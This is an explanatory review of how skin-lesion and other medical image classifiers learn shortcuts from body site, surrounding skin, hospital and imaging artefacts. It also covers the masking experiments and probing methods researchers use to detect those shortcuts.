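# Body site and surrounding skin as shortcuts in medical image classifiers

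## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on the skin around a lesion?

A skin-lesion classifier is a computer program that takes a picture of a lesion, which is any mark on the skin, and estimates how likely it is to be cancer. A lesion can be benign (harmless), like an ordinary mole (a naevus), or malignant (cancerous), like a melanoma. Developers want the program to judge the lesion by its own colours, edges and structures. But the picture nearly always includes some of the surrounding skin, or background, which looks different on different parts of the body. A classifier relies on the background if its output changes when the background changes and the lesion stays exactly the same.

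### From pixels to a diagnosis

To a computer, a colour picture is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this field, that makes about 150,000 numbers. A neural network passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the layer before it and applies a simple non-linear step. In the convolutional networks of most older skin studies, the early layers respond to small bits of edge, colour and texture, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. The last layer reduces everything to one raw score, the logit, here written z. The sigmoid function then turns the logit into a probability of malignancy:

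p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of +2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. Researchers often measure how much altering an image changes the logit rather than the probability, because near 0 and 1 a large change in the logit can barely change the probability.

Developers set the weights by training the network on thousands of pictures with known labels, from biopsies or from expert opinion. For each picture, the network outputs the probability p that the lesion is malignant. The cross-entropy loss is then −ln p if the lesion is malignant and −ln(1 − p) if it is benign. A melanoma that gets a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gets 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. An algorithm adjusts the weights a little to lower the average loss, then repeats this many times. The label applies to the whole picture, and the loss doesn't specify which pixels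 belong to the lesion, so a background pattern that correlates with the label can lower the loss just as well as a pattern inside the lesion.

Turning a probability into a decision requires a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions labeled malignant at that threshold, and specificity is the share of benign lesions labeled benign. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant image scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

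In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained six melanoma classifiers on one public collection and measured AUCs of 0.870 to 0.913 on test pictures from it. A seventh classifier, trained on a different collection, reached 0.833 on pictures from that collection but only 0.673 on pictures from the first. An AUC describes a classifier's performance on a particular test set, and it depends only on the order of the scores, regardless of what produced that order.

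### What the pictures show besides the lesion

A dermoscopic image comes from a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that a doctor holds against or just above the skin. The frame usually contains no nose, ear or fingernail to show where on the body the lesion is. The rest of the image shows the surrounding skin at very close range, with its pores, creases, hairs and small vessels, and sometimes a ruler, an ink mark or a gel bubble from the examination.

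A clinical image is an ordinary photograph, now often taken with a phone, and it may include an eyebrow, a hairline or a shirt collar. How much skin it shows depends on whoever framed and cropped it. In *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, tight framing made it hard to judge sun damage and other pigmented spots near the lesion. Some newer collections, such as *MILK10k* (2025), contain both clinical and dermoscopic images.

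Four collections recur throughout the research on this subject:

- The International Skin Imaging Collaboration, ISIC, keeps the largest public collection of quality-controlled dermoscopic images. Its archive now has over 500,000 public images, from leading clinics in many countries and from many devices. Researchers mostly use dated releases such as ISIC 2017 or ISIC 2020.
- HAM10000 contains 10,015 dermoscopic images of pigmented lesions from Vienna and from Queensland, Australia. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, describe how they removed pictures with clothing, jewellery or tattoos and deliberately kept those with body hair.
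- Fitzpatrick17k is a set of 16,577 clinical images of 114 skin conditions, which Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, drew from two online atlases and labelled by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-point scale that serves as a rough measure of skin tone. Biopsies are not known to back the diagnoses. The set also has many near-duplicates: *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) retains 11,394 images after removing them.
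- Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) is small but has a biopsy behind every lesion. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, assembled its 656 clinical photographs at Stanford, across light and dark skin. Clinic staff take such photographs from about six inches away, and dermatologists cropped out full faces and identifiable tattoos before release.

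Older classifiers have performed poorly on DDI. One network trained on HAM10000 had an AUC of 0.92 on its own test data but 0.67 on DDI, where it called most lesions benign at its original threshold. This drop can't all be attributed to the background, because the skin tones, the mix of diseases and the type of picture also differed between the two datasets.

### Shortcuts, localised and diffuse

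Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder, more realistic conditions. The word has also come to mean the image feature that such a rule depends on, which predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it where the model is used. The standard example, which Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) repeat in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, is a cow detector that responds to grass and fails on a cow at the beach.

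*Beyond Classification* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, image borders, background textures and anatomical context among the shortcuts in medical images, and describes them all as clinically irrelevant. That description seems too sweeping for body site, the part of the body on which a lesion sits, because some of the signs doctors use to recognise melanoma depend on where it is, as Tschandl and colleagues point out.

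The best-known skin shortcuts are localised cues, which are confined to a small region of the picture. Surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink before they cut it out. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how the ink affected a network that was already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 naevi (harmless moles) and 23 melanomas, with and without ink. The network correctly classified 90 of the 107 naevi without ink and 49 with it, so specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

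Sensitivity, already 95.7%, rose to 100% because the ink pushed scores up. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, since it depends on how the scores are ordered, and that order stays mostly the same if the scores of moles and melanomas rise together. The AUC alone would therefore not have shown most of the damage. The ink probably raised scores because it was more common in the melanoma pictures used for training, though the experiment did not test this.

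Cropping the inked pictures down to the lesion raised specificity to 97.2%, well above the figure for the uncropped pictures without ink. Removing ink cannot explain that difference, because the uncropped pictures had none. The surrounding skin may also have caused false positives, or the network may have done better when the lesion filled more of the frame.

The other classic case involves coloured calibration patches, stickers that help to correct the colours of a photograph. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images from the ISIC archive (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard network on these images. When they then pasted patches next to cancers, sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Filling in the same area with artificial skin caused no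 such drop, so the patch itself was responsible rather than the loss of what it covered.

A learned link between patches and benign lesions doesn't explain the whole drop. A second network, trained after the team had painted the patches out of every training picture, still fell from 0.839 to 0.512 when patches appeared at test time. An unfamiliar object may disrupt the network's predictions, which could account for part of the effect.

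A person can point at ink or a patch in an image, crop it out or paint over it. Diffuse cues can't be isolated this way. The same mole would be surrounded by visible pores and fine hair on a cheek, by thick hairs on a scalp, and by broader, plainer skin on a back. Covering any one corner of the background would still leave the site recognisable, because the information is spread over much or all of the image, in texture, hair cover and colour. Overall brightness, an example from *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is just as hard to trace to particular pixels. Such cues can affect the output. The same team found that face and scalp backgrounds lowered one model's predicted malignancy.

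Boland and colleagues compared the two kinds of cue directly by adding either faint random noise over the whole image or a small square in a fixed spot to ISIC pictures. During training, the cue matched the label 95% of the time. At test time, it was equally common in both classes, and the team compared sensitivity between pictures that fitted the training pattern and pictures that broke it. The gap was 0.86 for the square and 0.96 for the noise. The noise result is harder to interpret because noise also degrades the picture. A network trained on clean images already had a gap of 0.41 with noise, against 0.06 with the square. Training with either cue still made the gap much larger.

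In a companion test on chest X-rays, where the cue matched the label perfectly, the noise made the network overconfident from its earliest layers, while the squares did so mainly in later ones. Early layers detect simple textures, so the network may need very little processing to use a diffuse cue. Random noise is much cruder than pores and hair, though, so real skin could behave differently.

### Body site, position in the frame and hospital

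"Where the lesion is" can mean its place on the body or its place in the picture. A scalp lesion, for example, can appear in the middle of the frame or in a corner. In most HAM10000 images the lesion is central, partly because Tschandl and colleagues cropped many of the Vienna pictures that way. A network trained on them might do badly with off-centre lesions from any part of the body because of the framing. An audit can also detect reliance on body site but fail to detect reliance on position in the picture, or the reverse. The method of Janizek and colleagues picked up face and scalp backgrounds in skin photographs, but in tests on simple drawn shapes it failed to pick up differences between left and right or between top and bottom.

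The hospital's influence is harder to separate out. Chest X-rays often carry a small marker for the patient's left or right side, and its style varies by hospital. Early studies with attribution maps, which score each pixel by its contribution to the output, showed networks responding to this marker. The marker is localised, but a clinic's camera, lighting and scanning protocol can also leave traces across the whole image.

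In HAM10000, the appearance of the skin around a lesion varies with the clinic. The Vienna patients came to a referral centre for people at high risk of melanoma, and many had a large number of moles. The Queensland patients came to a primary care practice in a region with a high rate of skin cancer. They typically have severe sun damage, often with brown spots and widened vessels visible around the lesion. The two clinics also used different devices. A sun-damaged background in this dataset might therefore indicate a face or a forearm, or it might indicate only that the image came from Queensland. Showing that a classifier responds to sun-damaged skin is not enough to show that it relies on body site. That requires images in which the site changes while the clinic, camera and framing stay the same.

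### The clinical stake

The danger is that the classifier will miss a cancer because it is on a part of the body where the training data held few cancers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 100 back lesions in a training set are malignant, but only 2 of every 100 scalp lesions are. Those rates are about 2.5 apart on the logit scale. A network that has learned this difference and adds it to the evidence from the lesion gives a melanoma on the scalp a logit 2.5 lower than it gives the same melanoma on the back. If the logit is +1 on the back, the predicted probability of malignancy is 0.73. On the scalp, the logit is −1.5 and the probability is 0.18. At the threshold of 0.4 that Nauta and colleagues used, the classifier flags the melanoma on the back and misses the one on the scalp.

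If scalp lesions in the clinic were malignant that rarely, the discount would be reasonable on average. But the rates in a training set also reflect what doctors chose to photograph, remove and archive. HAM10000 leaves out lesions of the eye, the mucous membranes and the skin under the nails. DDI contains only lesions that clinicians chose to biopsy. The melanomas in *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* came mainly from skin other than the face, hands and feet.

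Janizek and colleagues warn that a model that underestimates the risk of cancer at certain body sites could lead to missed diagnoses, and that this problem would be hard to detect with standard performance tests. For example, if a test set has 500 melanomas and five of them are on the scalp, a classifier that misses all five loses only one percentage point of sensitivity.

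## How does a classifier come to know where on the body a lesion sits?

Most lesion classifiers receive only a picture as input, with no label for body site. They can still learn to use the site, but only if it correlates with diagnosis in the training data, the pictures contain some sign of it, and using that sign lowers the training loss.

### How diagnosis and body site become associated

Jaworek-Korjakowska, Brodzicki and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Based Approach*, sorted 7,222 HAM10000 pictures by body site. Melanomas made up 102 of the 702 pictures from the face and head (14.5%), 490 of the 6,225 from the trunk, arms and legs (7.9%), and 16 of the 295 from the palms and soles (5.4%). The odds of melanoma were about twice as high for face and head pictures as for trunk and limb pictures. The figure for palms and soles is based on very few cases, and the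 counts leave out the other skin cancers in the collection, such as basal cell carcinoma.

This association is partly biological, since ultraviolet light causes most skin cancer and some parts of the body get far more of it than others. It also depends on who ends up in a clinic's records. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* gives the example of a hospital that offers lung screening to people at high risk but is in a district full of students, few of whom qualify. Most of the people it screens come from far away, so living far away is associated with high risk in its data, although neither causes the other. An algorithm that had patients' addresses could use them to predict risk.

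Skin clinics could produce the same effect. If people show a doctor almost any new spot on the face, but only alarming ones on the back, a larger share of the back lesions on file will be malignant, even if the true risk is the same. Doctors' reluctance to cut into a face could raise the share of malignant facial lesions in a biopsy-based collection, because only the most suspicious ones would get a biopsy. Pooling data from two clinics, such as the Vienna and Queensland ones behind HAM10000, will also link body site to malignancy if the clinics differ both in the sites they photograph and in how often the lesions are malignant.

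The association between body site and malignancy can change direction from one collection to the next. Face images have the highest melanoma rate in these HAM10000 counts, but Janizek and colleagues found a model whose predicted malignancy was lower for images with face or scalp backgrounds.

### How a picture shows the site

Clinical photographs often show the body site, and in a dermoscopic image, skin texture and hair can still reveal it. Palms and soles, for example, have parallel ridges and no hair. Skin colour and sun damage differ between clothed and exposed skin, though sun damage can also be a valid clue to the diagnosis.

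The lesion itself can also show the site. On the trunk, melanomas often have an irregular brown or black network of pigment. On the face, follicle openings interrupt the pigment and produce a pattern called a pseudonetwork. On palms and soles, the pigment of a melanoma tends to run along the ridges. Cropping a picture tightly around the lesion would therefore not remove all information about body site.

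Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues tested whether networks can identify the body site from dermoscopic images alone. They took five networks already trained on everyday photographs and trained each to sort HAM10000 pictures into the three groups above. Because trunk and limb pictures far outnumbered the rest, the team added rotated, sheared and zoomed copies, 21 for each palm or sole picture and nine for each face picture. They tested on 20% of the dataset and averaged the results of five runs. The best network, EfficientNetB0, reached 91.45% accuracy, and the weakest, Xception, reached 86.7%.

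Those figures are hard to judge without a baseline. Trunk and limb pictures made up 86% of the originals, so a program that always answered "trunk or limbs" would score 86% on a test set with that mix. If the test set included the extra copies, the groups would be about equal in size and the same program would score about a third. The team made the copies after splitting the data, but that doesn't settle whether the test set included them, and they didn't report accuracy for each site. They also didn't separate body site from clinic, so differences between Vienna and Queensland pictures may have helped the classifier.

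The team used Grad-CAM, which shows attribution as a heat map, to see which regions the networks relied on, and measured how much of the heat fell inside the lesion's outline. Most of it fell on the lesion for the face and trunk, but on the surrounding skin for palms and soles, which is consistent with the networks using the skin ridges there.

The face and trunk result is consistent with the pigment patterns described above, but it doesn't rule out pores or hair as cues, because a heat map can miss a cue spread across the picture. The best network's heat maps tended to cover very large areas. In the example pictures, two weaker networks relied mostly on the surroundings and assigned their answers probabilities of 0.4 to 0.7, while the two most accurate networks relied on the lesion and assigned probabilities close to 1.

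### Why training picks it up

If a network can't tell the pictures in a group apart, it minimizes the cross-entropy loss for that group by outputting the group's share of malignant lesions as its probability. Suppose half the pictures in a training set show the trunk and half show the face, and 20% of the trunk pictures and 5% of the face pictures are melanomas. A network that has learned nothing does best by outputting 12.5% for every picture, with an average loss of 0.377. If it learns only to tell faces from trunks, it can output 20% for trunks and 5% for faces, which lowers the loss to 0.349. Because training only minimizes the loss, it favors this change even though the network has still learned nothing about melanoma.

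Once the network has also learned something about lesions, it can combine the two kinds of evidence. The standard rule for this, Bayes' rule, works with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a lesion's appearance multiplies the odds of melanoma by 4, wherever the lesion sits.

| Where the lesion is | Melanoma rate | Odds before | Odds after | Correct probability |
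|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk, training data | 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Face, training data | 5% | 1 to 19 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Face, new clinic | 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

In the new clinic, half of the facial lesions that look like this are melanomas, but the classifier still gives each one a 17% probability of melanoma. It lowers the logit by about 1.6 for a lesion on the face, which is right only where facial lesions are malignant as rarely as in the training data.

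With the real HAM10000 rates, a lesion of this kind would get about 40% on the face, 25% on the trunk or limbs and 19% on a palm or sole. A classifier that learned those rates would be most likely to underrate lesions on the hands and feet. The calculation assumes that appearance counts equally at every site. Site-specific pigment patterns make that doubtful, so a real network's adjustment could be more complicated.

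### Cues that experts cannot see

A dermatologist can see pores and ridges once someone points them out, but some diffuse cues are invisible even to experts. In the best-known case, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. The researchers define race as a social category, not a genetic one, and radiologists generally believe that nobody can identify it from an X-ray. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the collection used for training, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from other collections.

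The obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build together gave at most 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95.

The team then filtered the X-rays to find out which parts of the image carried the information. A low-pass filter keeps the broad areas of light and dark and blurs the detail, while a high-pass filter keeps the fine detail and removes the broad areas. Networks trained on either kind of image still predicted race well over a wide range of filter settings. The AUC stayed high even for some high-pass images so degraded that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

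*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study, gives more detail on the cropping tests. The team divided each chest X-ray into a grid of nine equal cells. Networks trained with any one cell blacked out still had AUCs of 0.90 or 0.91 for telling White patients from others. Networks trained on a single cell had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.88 for the top row, 0.81 to 0.82 for the middle row and 0.60 to 0.75 for the bottom row. The published paper describes one ninth of the picture as almost as good as the whole in most cases, which fits the top row but overstates the results for the other two.

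The team also trained a network on whole pictures and tested it on pictures with parts hidden. Its AUCs fell from 0.93–0.94 to 0.85–0.87 with the lungs hidden, and to 0.68–0.74 with only the lungs visible. With the regions that heat maps marked as important covered, they were 0.79–0.88. These results suggest that the information was not confined to any single region. Even pictures shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels gave AUCs of 0.63–0.66.

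Much of the later work on the source of the signal points to how staff take the pictures. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the signal lies in the number of pixels at each grey level, with all anatomy discarded. Those counts alone are enough to identify race, according to the summary in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026). Sutariya and Petersen also cite a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that view position, meaning how the patient stands or lies relative to the X-ray beam, is a major contributor.

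*RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, likewise attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race predictions from heart ultrasound were weaker, carried over poorly between institutions, and seemed to depend on known confounders.

These explanations are probably incomplete. The networks of Gichoya and colleagues also predicted race well when trained on images from one hospital or one type of equipment, so differences between hospitals can't fully explain the result. Differences in how staff position patients within a hospital could still contribute. The lesson for skin images is that asking dermatologists whether they can see the body site is a poor test of whether a network can detect it.

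### Staining as a mark of the hospital

Tissue slides also have a diffuse cue, and its origin is better understood. Laboratories colour tissue with two dyes, purple haematoxylin and pink eosin, and the shade depends on the dye recipe and the staining time. Scanners add further differences. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection to which many hospitals contributed.

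A network trained to identify the hospital that had supplied each slide reached an average AUC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients probably explain little of the result. Standard methods for evening out the slides' colours lowered the AUC but left it above 0.85 on average. These methods correct overall colour and brightness much better than they correct fine texture.

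Hospitals also treat different patients, so a slide's stain can predict facts about the patient. Howard and colleagues tested for this by comparing the usual data split, in which slides from the same hospital appear in both the training and test sets, with a stricter one that keeps all of a hospital's slides in one set. Under the stricter split, the AUC for predicting genetic ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is no better than guessing. Of the 56 features that networks could predict under the usual split, 20 were no longer detectable under the stricter one. Some features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade in head and neck cancer, showed no drop.

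This is stronger evidence than the hospital-naming result, because it concerns what the predictions depended on. The networks seemed to detect ancestry in tumours, but in breast cancer they were apparently detecting hospitals. Similarly, a lesion classifier that appears to detect melanoma could be partly detecting backs and faces. The usual random split would not reveal this, because site and diagnosis are associated in the same way in the test and training pictures.

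### Readable does not mean used

If a network can learn to name the body site from an image, the image contains that information. But a network trained for diagnosis may not encode the site in its internal features, and even if it does, its diagnosis may not depend on it.

Researchers usually answer the first of these with a probe. They freeze a trained diagnostic network, remove its last layer and train a new last layer to predict the attribute of interest. Banerjee and colleagues did this with a network trained to find disease in chest X-rays, and the new layer predicted race with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* extends the finding to networks for eye and skin images, whose features carry information about age, race and sex. (Networks can also predict a patient's sex directly from dermoscopic images.)

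Gichoya and colleagues concluded that diagnostic models appear to use their ability to recognise race. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues objected that a probe can't establish this. A probe should be able to find an attribute that influences the diagnosis, but it may also find one that doesn't, because the probe's new layer learns its own weights and the model's original last layer may combine the same features quite differently.

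Suppose a network has two internal features, a and b, and its malignancy logit is a + b. A picture of a back has a = 2 and b = 0, and a picture of a face has a = 0 and b = 2. Both get a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88. But a − b is +2 for the back and −2 for the face, so a probe that computes a − b can tell the sites apart, although the difference has no effect on the diagnosis.

Probes also need a baseline, because a network's features may reveal an attribute even if the network didn't learn it for the task. *Biased data, biased AI* tested how accurately a network's features could identify which of more than 140 institutions had supplied a tissue slide. Accuracy was 70% for a network trained only on non-medical pictures and 86% for one trained to classify cancers. Sutariya and Petersen report that Glocker's team could predict race about as well from diagnostic X-ray networks as from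 a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that training on disease added little information about race.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 chest X-rays to measure separately how well patient attributes can be predicted from a network's features and how much the diagnostic layer uses them. For each of 24 attributes, they removed the part of the features that was linearly predictable from the attribute, retrained the diagnostic layer and recorded how far its AUC fell. Sex was the easiest attribute to predict, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001. Race could be predicted with an AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it caused the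 largest drop, 0.018.

Small drops in performance after an attribute is removed don't prove that the original classifier didn't use it. The retrained diagnostic layer can compensate for a lost feature with correlated ones, and the removal was incomplete, since a non-linear probe could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* instead checks whether performance gaps between patient groups rise and fall with how strongly the model encodes the attribute.

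The attributes that mattered most to Kim and colleagues' classifiers were the ones most strongly associated with the findings in the data. The strength of that association explained about half of the variation in the AUC drops, and readability added very little. If the same holds for skin, body site is a more plausible shortcut than its readability alone suggests, because its association with melanoma in HAM10000 is fairly strong. But Kim and colleagues studied X-rays from a single hospital, and showing whether a skin classifier uses body site as a shortcut requires testing its diagnoses directly.

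## How well can a classifier diagnose when the lesion is hidden?

To test whether a classifier can diagnose from the background, researchers hide the lesion. They outline each lesion in a set of labelled pictures, by hand or with a segmentation network (a program that traces objects), and paint over everything inside the outline. A classifier then classifies the masked pictures as benign or malignant. The researchers compare its AUC with the chance level of 0.5 and with the AUC that the same kind of network gets on unmasked pictures.

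The meaning of the result depends on whether the training pictures are masked as well as the test pictures. If a new network is trained and tested on masked pictures, an AUC above 0.5 shows that the remaining pixels contain usable information about the diagnosis. It doesn't show that an ordinary classifier, trained with the lesion in view, uses any of it. To test that, the researcher has to take an ordinary classifier and mask only the test pictures. If the classifier responded to nothing outside the lesion, and the black patch itself had no effect, every picture would get the same score and the AUC would be 0.5. But a low AUC could mean either that the classifier makes little use of what surrounds the lesion or that the large black patch, which is unlike anything in the training pictures, disrupted it.

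### Hiding the lesion in dermoscopic images

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They made four versions of each dermoscopic image, each with less of what a dermatologist would use:

- Full image: nothing is hidden.
- Only skin: the pixels inside the lesion's outline are black, which removes its colours and structures but leaves its silhouette.
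- Bounding box: a black rectangle covers the whole lesion and hides its border as well.
- 70% box: the rectangle measures at least 250 by 250 pixels in a picture of 299 by 299, so for most lesions it no longer shows their size.

The team trained a separate network on each version and tested it on the same version. They used 2,594 images from ISIC and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. All showed melanomas, naevi or seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless growths. In some runs the training and test images came from the same collection, split at random ten times. In others the network trained on all the ISIC images and was tested on all the Atlas ones. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, a follow-up, list the average AUCs:

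| Version | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Only skin | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Bounding box | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| 70% box | 0.711 | 0.715 |

With completely black pictures, the AUC was 0.50, which is chance level. The runs within the Atlas, shown as charts in the 2019 paper, followed the same general pattern, and the AUC with the 70% box was still above 0.67. Hiding the lesion made little difference for the cases that the Atlas rates as hard to diagnose, because the network did poorly on them even with the lesion visible.

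Later papers quote other figures for this experiment. *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2020) gives 0.774 for the background alone, close to the only-skin result on ISIC. *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*, by Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, gives 0.74 for the 70% box and 0.88 for full images. It attributes both figures to ISIC, but neither matches the ISIC results, so they may come from the Atlas runs.

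On ISIC, a network trained with the 70% box over the lesion kept 58% of the full image's margin over guessing (0.211 out of 0.363). That network could learn only from the background, which may largely repeat what the lesion shows, so the 58% doesn't measure how much an ordinary classifier relies on the background.

In their presentation of the work, Bissoto and colleagues compare the 0.71 with an AUC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists who could see the lesions. The comparison is not very informative, because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 ISIC images and had not trained on thousands of pictures from the same archive. On the Atlas, a seven-point checklist of features inside the lesion reaches an AUC of 0.917, far above anything the networks achieved without the lesion.

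### What the mask itself gives away

A black patch in the shape of a lesion still shows how large the lesion is and how ragged its edge is. Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025) argued in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* that networks could have relied on this information rather than some hidden bias in the skin. They used the share of the image under the mask as the melanoma score, without a network. On their ISIC test set, this score had an AUC of 0.72 for the silhouette, 0.72 for the bounding box and 0.62 for the 70% box. On 25,849 images from a hospital in Modena, the AUCs were 0.70, 0.69 and 0.65, so the association isn't limited to ISIC. Networks that saw only a black-and-white outline did better on ISIC, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85.

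Bolelli and colleagues also object to the use of AUC. Their outline network had an AUC of 0.80 but caught only 6.6% of melanomas at the default threshold of 0.5. This is a fair warning about clinical usefulness, but it has little bearing on whether diagnostic information is present, because the same network caught 85% of melanomas, at a specificity of 53%, with a threshold of about 0.06.

Whether size counts as a shortcut is less clear. Dermatologists treat a large diameter as a warning sign, but dermoscopic images vary in scale, so the share of the frame that a lesion fills is a poor measure of its actual width. Bolelli and colleagues suggest that melanomas fill more of the frame partly because a large cancer with blurred edges is hard to fit into a picture. If so, the cue would depend on how people take the pictures, though it would not be in the surrounding skin.

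Their images differ from those of the 2019 study, so the difference between the two sets of AUCs would be an unreliable measure. The 2020 follow-up allows a better comparison, although Bissoto and colleagues didn't design it for this. They replaced each background pixel with the average of the pixels at that position across the training images, then trained and tested the networks again. When the lesion is also blacked out, the only information specific to each image should be the shape, size and position of the mask.

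On ISIC, the AUC was then 0.727 with the silhouette, 0.670 with the bounding box and 0.598 with the 70% box, so the real background had added about 0.05, 0.10 and 0.11 respectively. It had added only 0.03, 0.04 and 0.07 for networks tested on the Atlas, which suggests that some of the background information doesn't carry over between collections.

The objection is largely right about silhouettes, where the mask alone gives more than four fifths of the margin above guessing. With the 70% box, the mask alone gives a little under half. The box can still reveal a lesion's size or position, because a very large lesion needs a larger box, and when a lesion is off-centre, part of its box falls outside the picture. The rest of the margin with the 70% box seems to come from the visible background.

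Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, used masks that follow the lesion's shape, arguing that rectangles destroy information doctors need. Such masks can't settle the question of leakage because they preserve the lesion's shape, which is the information that might leak. The results are also hard to interpret. A network trained on HAM10000 had an accuracy of 82.2% on full images and exactly 80.88% with each of four quite different sets of masks alone. Roughly 80% of HAM10000 images are benign if precancerous lesions count as malignant, so a network that always answered "benign" would score about the same. The identical figures suggest that the network did this. Trivedi and colleagues gave no AUCs, and they describe the masks as covering the lesion in one place and capturing it in another.

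A cleaner design would black out the same area in every picture, so that the mask wouldn't reveal the lesion's size or position. Lesions that don't fit under the mask would have to be left out.

### Does a classifier trained on whole pictures use the background?

The networks above were given images without the lesion, so their results show only that the background contains information. Several teams have instead hidden the background and kept the lesion. With the lesion visible against the averaged background, the AUC in the 2020 follow-up fell from 0.863 to 0.815 on ISIC and from 0.835 to 0.771 on the Atlas.

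Nunnari and colleagues found smaller losses with 7,818 ISIC images of melanomas and naevi. Blacking out the outer 30% of each picture lowered the AUC from 0.948 to 0.937, and blacking out everything but the lesion and a narrow rim lowered it to 0.930. On two smaller collections, of 900 and 170 images, the AUC differences were too noisy to interpret. *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* likewise reports significantly worse classification when all the background was removed.

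These losses are small compared with how well a network can diagnose from the background alone, which suggests that much of the background information is redundant once the lesion is visible. But each team retrained its networks after masking, and a retrained network can learn to get from the lesion what the original network got from the skin. A loss also doesn't always indicate a shortcut, since a lesion's colour relative to the normal skin around it may be useful for diagnosis.

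Masking only at test time avoids the retraining problem, and the fullest example comes from chest X-rays. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a public collection, labelled for five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs). They prepared five versions of each X-ray: the full image, the image with the lungs removed along their outline, the image with a box around the lungs removed, the lungs alone, and the box alone. They trained networks on each version and tested every network on all five.

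Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the lungs boxed out had AUCs of at least 0.74 for every condition. A simple baseline model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on the condition. For pneumonia, the baseline's AUC was 0.60, compared with at least 0.74 for the networks, so the images without lungs contained information beyond those three facts.

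For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better on pictures without lungs than on pictures with only lungs. When the pictures showed only the lungs, cropped exactly to their outline on a black background, the AUC for three of the conditions was near or below 0.5. The comparison isn't quite even, because the lungs-only pictures differed more from the training images. The network's internal features for lungs-only pictures had an average similarity of 0.76 to those for the full images, compared with 0.90 for pictures without lungs, where 1 means the features point in the same direction.

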